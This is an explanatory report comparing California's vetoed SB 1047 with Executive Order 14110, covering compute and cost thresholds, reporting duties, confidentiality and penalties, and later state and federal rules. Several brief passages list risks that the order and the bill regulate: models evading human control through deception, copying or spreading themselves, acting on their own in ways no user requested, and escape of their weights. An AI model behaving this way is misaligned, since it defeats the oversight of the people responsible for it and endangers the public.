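# California's SB 1047 and Federal Oversight under Executive Order 14110

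## The executive order, the bill and the bodies named in them

California Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Developers of such models already had to report to the federal government under Executive Order 14110, an order on AI that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The bill and the order overlapped enough to raise the question of whether California needed its own law. Because of the veto, SB 1047 never took effect, and no company ever had to comply with both.

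### How an executive order differs from a statute

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it normally stays in force until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is a written directive that the president can issue without a vote in Congress. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that neither the Constitution nor any statute defines executive orders, though presidents since George Washington have used them. An order has the force of law only if it rests on a power the president already has under Article II of the Constitution or a statute that delegates authority from Congress. The AI order relied on statutory powers, using the Defense Production Act for reports from developers and emergency economic powers for checks on foreign cloud customers.

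A president can generally revoke a predecessor's executive order by issuing a new one. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that made federal contractors tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009. Congress can also nullify an order that rests on authority it delegated to the president, and no order can spend more than Congress has appropriated.

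The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), is a set of instructions to agencies. It tells the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from AI companies, so a company did not have to report anything under the order until Commerce acted. The closing provisions add that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so an outsider could not have sued under it if Commerce had missed a deadline. Companies did have some recourse, since Richards notes that courts can review what an agency does to carry out an order, even where they cannot directly review the president's own act. SB 1047, by contrast, addressed developers directly, and the state Attorney General could have sued those who broke it.

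### What sections 4.1 and 4.2 of the order required

The order takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register and covers many subjects, including visas, civil rights and federal hiring. Most of its overlap with SB 1047 is in two parts of section 4.

Section 4.1 of the executive order gave the Commerce Secretary 270 days, until late July 2024, to produce guidelines through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. NIST had to write companion documents to two existing frameworks, on managing AI risk and on secure software, and begin work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also had to issue guidelines on red-teaming, meaning structured tests in which people look for flaws in an AI system, often by attacking it as an adversary would. The Department of Energy had to develop tools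 to check whether a model's outputs could amount to nuclear, biological or chemical threats, among others. Section 4.1 did not require developers to follow the guidelines or run any tests.

Section 4.2 set out the order's obligations on companies. Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a broadly capable model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The reports covered training plans, the ownership and protection of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) and the results of red-team tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total power. The order set size thresholds for models and clusters that applied until Commerce set its own. The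 rest of section 4.2 concerned cloud providers, companies that rent out computing power, for which Commerce only had to *propose* regulations. These would require American providers to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity, and to make their foreign resellers verify the identity of their own foreign customers.

### The AI Safety Institute

Section 4 of the order does not name the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the federal body that came to test advanced models. The order assigns the relevant work to the Secretary of Commerce and NIST. It does name the similar-sounding Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, an unrelated committee that advises the Secretary of Homeland Security on critical infrastructure.

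On 1 November 2023, two days after the order, the Commerce Department announced that it would establish the U.S. AI Safety Institute through NIST. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was attending an AI safety summit in Britain at the time. According to the department's press release, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the institute would help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, provide test environments for researchers, and support the department's duties under the order. *The US Commerce Department is Creating an AI Safety Agency*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell, treats the president's direction to create the institute as separate from the order, whereas NIST (2023) described the institute and an accompanying consortium of outside organisations as part of its response to the order.

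The institute was a means of doing work under the order, not an office created by section 4. This distinction matters because revoking an order cancels its instructions but does not automatically close an office that has another basis. The Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute* reports that Congress's appropriations for fiscal year 2024 included $10 million to set up the institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, took charge in February 2024.

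Unlike section 4 of the order, SB 1047 named the institute. The bill required developers to consider guidance from the institute and NIST, and required the state's own audit rules and safety guidance to be at least consistent with theirs.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the enrolled version that both houses passed and sent to the governor, regulated "covered models", those above set levels of computing power and cost. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down fully, and put in place a written safety and security protocol, publishing a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" (mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage in specified circumstances, or something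 comparably grave), keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to implement safeguards. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, file annual compliance statements with the Attorney General and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill also prohibited retaliation against employees who reported violations or dangerous models to the state.

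### From introduction to veto

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* shows five rounds of amendments in the Senate, which then passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. Five more rounds followed in the Assembly, and the bill changed most in June and August.

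The June changes mostly strengthened the bill. Wiener amended it on 5 June, and the Assembly's privacy committee approved it 8 to 0 on 18 June with further amendments, which were added to the printed text two days later. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the analysis for that hearing, lists the main ones. The committee removed a "limited duty exemption", under which some models carried fewer obligations, and added audits by outside firms. It also placed the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, under a new Board of Frontier Models and let the division revise the computing threshold from 2027. Only the legislature could change the $100 million cost threshold.

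On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill 11 to 3, with amendments that Wiener had accepted after talks with industry. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly. Tech Policy Press lists five changes: the amendments replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, eliminated the Frontier Model Division, limited the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before harm occurs, added a threshold to protect startups that adapt open models, and changed the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* attributes the division's removal to worries about institutional overhead.

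The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" shifted the standard's focus from the result, whether a developer could vouch that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk, to the developer's conduct. Reasonable care is also a familiar idea in California law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill had already cited the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. Under the enrolled text, courts were to consider, among other things, how a developer's protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

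Some of the other differences between the June proposal and the final bill bear directly on the comparison with Washington:

| Provision | June proposal (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection) | Enrolled bill (California Legislature) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Frontier Model Division | Attorney General |
| Board of Frontier Models | Five members, supervising the division | Nine members, approving rules from the Government Operations Agency |
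| Outside audits begin | 2028 | 2026 |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training |

The bill thus no longer gave the state a dedicated office to read developers' filings, although it would have started the audits two years sooner. After final amendments on 22 August, the Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day. Newsom received the bill on 9 September and vetoed it on 29 September. CalMatters' *SB 1047* page lists it as failed.

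### Training compute and FLOP

Both the order and the bill decided whether a model was large enough for their rules to apply by the amount of arithmetic used to train it. A floating-point number represents a real number in a computer as a whole number scaled by a power of a fixed base, just as 1,500 can be written as 15 × 10². A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one operation on such numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training a model takes a vast number of these operations to adjust its weights, and the total is its training compute. Both texts also count integer operations, so developers cannot avoid the rules by doing the arithmetic in whole numbers.

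The executive order and the bill both set their main initial threshold for models at a total of 10²⁶ operations, and their threshold for computing clusters at a speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that threshold would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations if it ran at its theoretical maximum throughout. In practice it would take longer, because clusters don't sustain that speed.

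Legislators like compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it in advance. SB 1047's first duties applied before training began, when there was no model to test. But compute is only a proxy for danger, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged. It estimated that the most advanced models of mid-2024 used about a tenth of the compute in the bill's threshold, and thought that models of that size might one day cause critical harm while models above the threshold might be harmless. It was more worried about fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. A leaked and possibly unreliable specification put the original training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and OpenAI reported that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. If those figures are close to correct,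 someone could alter a model with less than a ten-millionth as much text as its original training used, and the added compute would barely count towards a threshold.

### Duplication, complement and conflict

A state duty can stand in three relations to a federal one, and an imaginary developer, Alder, can illustrate them.

Duplication means federal and state requirements impose the same duty on a company. For example, a federal rule and a state law might each require Alder to report any theft of its model weights within three days, with the same details. Alder would write one report and send it to two offices, and the only gain would be that a second government had a copy.

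Two regimes are complements when each does something the other does not. Suppose a federal rule requires Alder only to tell the federal government where it stores its weights, and a state law requires it only to keep that storage secure.

Two regimes conflict when obeying one breaks or frustrates the other. If a state law requires Alder to publish its test results within a month and a federal rule forbids publication on security grounds, Alder cannot obey both. In a softer kind of conflict, the federal government might allow publication but promise to keep reports confidential to encourage developers to be candid. Alder could then comply with both governments, but the state's publication duty would discourage that candour.

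These labels fit individual duties better than whole laws, since two laws can duplicate each other on reporting and complement each other on testing. SB 1047's duties were in addition to those under other laws, so a developer could not have met them merely by pointing to its federal filings. When the Government Operations Agency revised the computing thresholds, it had to take similar federal ones into account. The bill did not apply where federal law preempted (displaced) it, and its safety duties did not apply where they would strictly conflict with a developer's contract with a federal body. The contract exception was narrow, so a developer that had already supplied a model to a federal agency still had the same duties under the bill for every use outside the contract.

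## Which models each regime covered

Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 both used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The order defined a class of models by their capabilities and used the compute threshold to decide which of them a company had to report. SB 1047 used compute and cost to define the models it covered, which developers would then test to determine whether they were dangerous. In 2024 the two regimes would have covered almost the same large models, but cheaper computing or a change in federal or California policy could have made their coverage diverge.

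### Capability in the order, cost in the bill

Section 3(k) of the order defined a dual-use foundation model by five features. The model was trained on broad data, generally used self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data from other parts, without human labels), had at least tens of billions of parameters, and worked across a wide range of contexts. It also performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make or use weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. A model with these features met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from reaching the dangerous capabilities.

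A company cannot know before training whether a model will be a dual-use foundation model. Section 4.2(b) of Executive Order 14110 provided a test that companies could apply in advance. Until the Commerce Secretary set other technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA and protein sequences. This interim test did not depend on capability or the number of parameters. Taken literally, it included biology models too specialised to be dual-use foundation models and excluded general models that had dangerous capabilities but were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

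The California Legislature's enrolled text of SB 1047 covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The definition had no capability test, no minimum number of parameters and no separate threshold for biology. The developer had to calculate the cost itself, using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. A company with its own chips therefore had to count what it would have paid to rent them, and a model that qualified remained covered even if prices later fell.

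The bill treated heavy fine-tuning as creating a new covered model. It placed a developer's duties on any company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million.

| | Order's interim reporting test | SB 1047 until 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | Same test as general models |
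| Fine-tuned models | No separate test | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning and more than $10 million |
| Dangerous capability | In the definition, but not in the interim test | Not in the definition |

Under the initial thresholds, any newly trained model that met California's test also met the federal one. Only the order covered models trained mainly on biological sequence data with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations, and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of $100 million or less. Coverage of fine-tuned models was less clear, because the order did not specify whether the compute used to train the original model counted towards the modified version's total.

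### How falling prices would have changed California's coverage

A worked example shows how the cost test could have pulled the two regimes apart. It rests on two assumptions: each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training, and renting a chip costs $2 an hour. A chip then performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, which gives:

- 10²⁶ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 69.4 million chip-hours
- 69.4 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $139 million

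At that price, both regimes would cover a model trained with just over 10²⁶ operations. The next table keeps the same assumed chip speed and varies the price.

| Assumed price per chip-hour | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Compute that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |

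Once the price fell below about $1.44, a developer could train a model of this size without it meeting California's definition, though the federal threshold would still apply. The bill also raised its dollar limits with inflation every year from 2026. If inflation were 3 per cent a year, the $100 million limit would pass $109 million after three adjustments, and slightly more models would fall outside the definition.

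The assumed figures are at least the right order of magnitude. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Under the example's assumptions, that much computation would cost $50 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

Faster chips have the same effect as cheaper ones. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so each chip would have averaged roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second, a quarter of the speed in the example. At that speed and the same $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations would cost more than $500 million.

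The cost test had the advantage that it would have kept the bill's duties on the companies that spent the most. As computing became cheaper, the amount of computing needed to reach the threshold would have risen without any decision by a regulator. But a model is not safer because it costs less to train, so the test could also have exempted dangerous models.

The gap was widest for biology models. At the example's rates, 10²³ operations cost about $139,000, so the order could apply to a biology model that cost roughly one seven-hundredth of California's minimum. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10²⁵ operations in mid-2025 and found none, which suggests that SB 1047 would not have covered any specialised biology model.

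For fine-tuning, the compute limit of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have mattered more than the $10 million cost limit, since that much compute cost about $42 million in the example. The bill's duties extended to "covered model derivatives", such as copies of a covered model, but the final wording counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Taken literally, a copy with cheaper fine-tuning was neither a covered model nor a derivative, even though such small alterations had worried the Assembly's privacy committee in June. A court might have avoided that result, because the bill called for a liberal reading of its terms. The original developer also had to protect the covered model against unsafe modification and describe how its tests dealt with that risk.

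### Who could change the thresholds

Section 4.2(b) of the order directed the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly as needed, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The section set no deadline and listed no factors to weigh. The Secretary could have raised or lowered the compute limits or chosen a different technical measure. The Secretary could also have changed the threshold for computing clusters, a power California's agency lacked.

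SB 1047 required the Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the compute thresholds for training and fine-tuning by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The Board of Frontier Models had to approve the regulations before they took effect. If the agency missed the deadline, the original thresholds stayed in force until it adopted regulations. The agency could not change the $100 million and $10 million limits.

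The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had doubts about compute as a proxy for danger, so it expected that the compute limit might have to be raised or lowered. It also recognized that the legislature might have to amend the law if the cost of training at 10²⁶ operations fell below the $100 million threshold and such models proved broadly capable of critical harm.

Either government could have changed its computing limit without the other. If Commerce had lowered the federal limit to 10²⁵ operations, California's would have stayed at 10²⁶ until the state agency issued its regulations. Even a matching state limit would have had little effect because of the bill's $100 million cost threshold. In the example, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million and $100 million buys 7.2 × 10²⁵, so models below that level would have remained outside the bill whatever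 limit the agency set. If Commerce had instead raised its limit to 10²⁷ to reduce the number of reports, California could have kept regulating models between the two limits. The state agency could also have raised its limit while federal reporting continued at 10²⁶.

The bill bound the agency only loosely to outside standards. The agency's updated definition had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and "widely accepted national and international standards", and apply to models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. The June version used *greatest* rather than *significant* risk, which would have justified a narrower definition. The agency had to consider similar federal thresholds, public input and the compute behind any models identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm, but it did not have to adopt the federal figure. National and international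 standards also differed, since the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose "systemic risk".

### Models above 10²⁶ operations

No publicly known model had crossed the federal threshold when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset estimated to exceed 10²⁶ operations. But the order applied to companies that were still training a model or intended to. A training run the size of Grok 3's would have taken about 67 days even with 200,000 chips at the speed in the example, so the threshold probably applied to xAI before the revocation.

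The estimates below come from Epoch AI. The last two columns use the worked example's assumptions to show how far each model was from SB 1047's cost threshold.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Epoch AI's confidence | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | Price at which cost falls to $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Not stated | $694 million | $0.29 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High precision | $639 million | $0.31 |
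| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | $208 million | $0.96 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low precision | $89 million | Already below |

Grok 3 and Grok 4 would both have been covered models by a wide margin, but the status of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.5 is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a range that includes the 10²⁶ threshold. The GPT-4.5 figure dates from about mid-2025 and may be out of date. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI laws, reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10²⁶ operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

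Three is far fewer than the institute had expected. In May 2025 it projected about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its estimates for 2027 ranged from about 10, if investment stalled, to 80. Secrecy probably explains part of the shortfall. Any count of known models is a minimum, because Epoch AI had no compute estimate for several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose developers had disclosed too little.

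Growth in the size of training runs may also have slowed. Transformer reports the view that the pause is temporary and happened because companies ran short of chips and researchers found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance. An Epoch AI researcher told the publication that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 chips. If growth resumes as data centres open, a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ will cover many more models.

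### The thresholds that followed

SB 53, California's 2025 successor to the vetoed bill, kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but dropped the criterion based on the model's cost. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original run and later modifications. A foundation model must be broad in its data, outputs and uses, so SB 53, like SB 1047, does not cover a small specialised biology model.

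SB 53's revenue threshold applies to the company, so falling computing prices cannot remove a model from the law's coverage as they could have under SB 1047. A developer whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million counts as a large frontier developer and has additional duties. CSIS describes this threshold as a condition of coverage, but Gluck's comparison shows that some duties apply to every frontier developer.

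New York at first followed the older design. The version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model, meaning smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, if the compute cost more than $5 million. CSIS attributes that clause to alarm over DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 at a reported cost of $6 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and its final version dropped the distillation clause and adopted SB 53's combination of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue.

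CSIS groups Illinois' SB 315, which the state had approved by mid-2026, with the California and New York laws but gives no compute threshold for it, so the grouping does not show that the three states agreed on a number. A Michigan bill that had not passed by then would apply based on spending alone, covering developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on all their models over the previous 12 months.

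The federal government adopted a different kind of test. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model", which it left agencies to do by 1 August 2026, and that narrow criteria could leave gaps in coverage.

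State and federal definitions diverged because Trump revoked the federal compute threshold, California and New York kept the same figure, and the next federal definition dropped compute altogether. A company can tell from its training plans whether it will be a frontier developer in California, but its status under the 2026 order depends on a government decision. A model could fall under SB 53 alone if it has exceptional biological knowledge but ordinary hacking skills, or under the federal order alone if it is small but has exceptional hacking skills.

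### Arguments over compute thresholds

In his veto message, which CSIS quotes, Newsom objected to the bill because compute is a weak proxy for danger. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered, or more so, and that a law about the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. This criticism applied less to Executive Order 14110, which set a separate compute threshold for one kind of specialised model, biological models, at a thousandth of the general threshold.

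Newer methods have further weakened the connection between training compute and capability. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 use extra computing power when answering, which a training compute threshold does not count. Because of this extra computation, Epoch AI will not estimate such models' training compute from their benchmark scores. A developer can make its models more capable in this way without coming any closer to 10²⁶ operations.

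A fixed compute limit can also become too broad. Epoch AI concludes from its projections that any regulator using one must either raise it over time or prepare to deal with a large number of models. It still considers training compute a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, though the relationship is loose. When Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of models whose true figure it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Errors of that size make the estimates too imprecise to rank two similar models, but they can still distinguish models whose compute differs by a factor of a hundred.

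Precision also matters less if the threshold only decides which developers have to investigate. SB 1047 required developers of models above 10²⁶ operations to find out whether their models were dangerous, without presuming that every such model was. The benchmark in the 2026 federal order could not identify those developers before training, because it can measure only a model that already exists in some form.

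This reply works better against the objection that compute thresholds include harmless models than against the objection that they miss dangerous ones. The European Union partly addresses the second objection by letting its AI Office designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. An earlier version of SB 53 contained a weaker mechanism, which California's legislators later removed. If the Attorney General found that smaller or less advanced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office would have had to send the legislature a proposal, but extending the law to those developers would have required a new statute.

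## What developers had to report, and under what authority

A company that crossed the federal threshold had to describe its work to the Commerce Department in confidence. SB 1047 would have required the same company to publish a safety plan, certify each year that it had followed the law, and report dangerous incidents within three days. The two sets of filings would have had little in common beyond security measures and test results.

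### A federal report from start to finish

Section 4.2(a)(i) of Executive Order 14110 called for three main kinds of information "on an ongoing basis":

- current and planned work on training a dual-use foundation model, including the physical and digital protections that kept sophisticated attackers from tampering with the training
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them
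- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to improve the results and make the model more secure

Until NIST issued its guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report results only from tests they had already run. The requirement covered tests of whether a model could find and exploit software flaws, use software to influence real or virtual events, copy or spread itself, or make it easier for non-state actors to develop biological weapons.

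The Commerce Department began collecting reports on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls and studies the defence industry, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning models covered by the order. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), published as a press release on 9 September, describes this as a pilot survey and announces a permanent rule to follow it. The proposed rule appeared in the Federal Register (2024) two days later, and the public had until 11 October to comment.

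Under the rule, a company would have had to email the Bureau every quarter if it was training a model above the threshold or acquiring a large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The Bureau would then send questions on the order's three topics and anything else relevant to safety, reliability or national security. The company would have 30 days to answer. Companies that had fully answered the January survey would have to report only what had changed.

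Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, planned to start a large training run in August 2025. It would have had to notify the Bureau by 15 April. If the Bureau sent its questions on 1 May, Alder's answers would have been due by 31 May. If the answers were incomplete, the Bureau could have returned them and given Alder 14 days to fix them. Alder would have had seven days to answer any follow-up questions. Once it had no reportable activity under way or planned, it would have had to confirm this on seven quarterly dates in a row before it could stop filing. Training triggered the reporting requirement for models, so a company that only sold a finished model could eventually have stopped reporting on it.

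The Bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that the survey would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one full-time employee. Neither the order nor the rule required any tests, so the estimate only had to cover gathering and writing up information the companies already had.

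### Confidentiality and enforcement

The order's authority to require these reports came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep American industry ready to supply the national defence. The relevant provision is section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code under the title *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. If a company asks for confidential treatment, nobody may publish or disclose its information unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence. Anyone who wilfully breaks this rule, and any company that wilfully fails to report, faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

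The Bureau's general rule on industry surveys, in the Federal Register (2015), treats every response as confidential, even if the company has not asked for confidentiality. It delegates the decision to disclose to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security. Under the rule, if a company refuses to answer, the Bureau can issue a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. The Bureau considered the information from AI developers sensitive enough that it asked for public comment on how to collect and store it.

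The Bureau had not finalised the AI rule by 20 July 2026. The rule would have added section 702.7 to the regulations on industry surveys, but on that date the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, showed them ending at section 702.6. The regulations therefore never set a regular schedule for the order's "ongoing" reporting.

### What California would have received

All of SB 1047's filings would have gone to the Attorney General. Under the California Legislature's enrolled text, before training a model, the developer had to publish a redacted copy of its safety and security protocol and send the same copy to the Attorney General, who could ask for the full version. The protocol had to describe how the developer would protect and test the model and when it would shut the model down. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had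 followed it. The developer could redact only what it reasonably needed to in order to protect public safety, trade secrets or information confidential under state or federal law. After a material change to the protocol, the developer had 30 days to publish and send an updated copy.

SB 1047 would have required developers to submit a compliance statement within 30 days of a model's first release, or its first use for anything beyond training, testing or legal compliance, and then every year while the model remained in use. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign it. The statement would have covered the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause, the outcome of the developer's own assessment, and how the signatory had verified compliance. It would also have had to assess the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent critical harm even if the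 developer followed it.

SB 1047 would have required developers to keep detailed records of individual tests, but they would not have had to file them. The Attorney General would have received the outcome of the assessment and a description of the testing behind the developer's statement, while the federal government asked for the test results under Executive Order 14110.

Incident reports were due within 72 hours of the developer learning of an incident, or learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The bill listed several kinds of incident:

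- a model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested
- theft, leakage, malicious use or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm

The event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, which would have excluded routine faults.

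The proposed federal rule had no deadline for reporting incidents. Suppose that on 10 June, after answering the Bureau's questions, Alder discovered that someone had stolen its weights. SB 1047 would have required a report by 13 June. Under the federal rule, Alder's next notice would have been due on 15 July, and its answers to the Bureau's next questions on 14 August at the earliest. The Bureau could have asked sooner, but only if it had some reason to suspect a theft.

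The last type of filing was the report from a yearly outside audit, required from 1 January 2026. The report had to assess the developer's compliance and internal controls and identify any violations. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General. The state's binding audit rules were not due until a year later, so the first auditors might have had only the profession's best practices to guide them.

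The California Public Records Act lets the public request state documents. The bill expressly exempted protocols and audit reports held by the Attorney General from that act, but not compliance statements or incident reports. The Attorney General would have needed another legal ground to withhold those, so a developer reporting a theft might have given less detail.

The bill allowed its largest civil penalties only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. These penalties were capped at 10 per cent of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, or $13.9 million and $41.7 million for the $139 million training run in the earlier example. If a missing report had caused no harm or imminent threat, the Attorney General could still have sued for a court order and legal costs. Under federal law,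 wilfully failing to report was an offence even if nobody was hurt, but the maximum fine was tiny for a company that could afford such a training run.

### The filings compared

The federal timing in the table comes from the proposed rule. In the penalty column, "Federal" means the fine or prison term for wilful failure to report. "State" means a civil suit, in which the percentage penalty applied only if there was harm or an imminent threat.

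| Item | Recipient | Timing | Publicity | Penalty | Duplicated or distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training plans | Bureau of Industry and Security | Quarterly notice, then answers within 30 days | Confidential | Federal | Distinct |
| Security of training and weights | Both the Bureau and the Attorney General | Federal: answers within 30 days. State: protocol before training, updates within 30 days of a change | Federal answers confidential; redacted protocol public | Both | Duplicated |
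| Ownership and possession of weights | Bureau | Answers within 30 days | Confidential | Federal | Distinct |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Bureau (results); Attorney General (outcome and description) | Federal: answers within 30 days. State: in the compliance statement | Federal answers confidential; no express exemption for the state statement | Both | Partly duplicated |
| Location and power of computing clusters | Bureau | Quarterly notice, then answers within 30 days | Confidential | Federal | Distinct |
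| Testing and shutdown procedures | Attorney General | In the protocol, before training | Redacted copy public | State | Distinct |
| Signed statement of compliance | Attorney General | Within 30 days of first use, then yearly | No express exemption | State | Distinct |
| Safety incidents | Attorney General | Within 72 hours | No express exemption | State | Distinct |
| Audit report | Attorney General | Yearly from 2026 | Redacted copy public | State | Distinct |

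The federal and state requirements duplicated each other most clearly on security. Alder would have explained how it protected its weights both in its answers to the Bureau and in its state protocol. Federal confidentiality did not directly conflict with California's publication duty. Section 705 protects information the government obtains through it, but does not appear to stop a company from publishing its own account. SB 1047 also let developers redact information that federal law made confidential.

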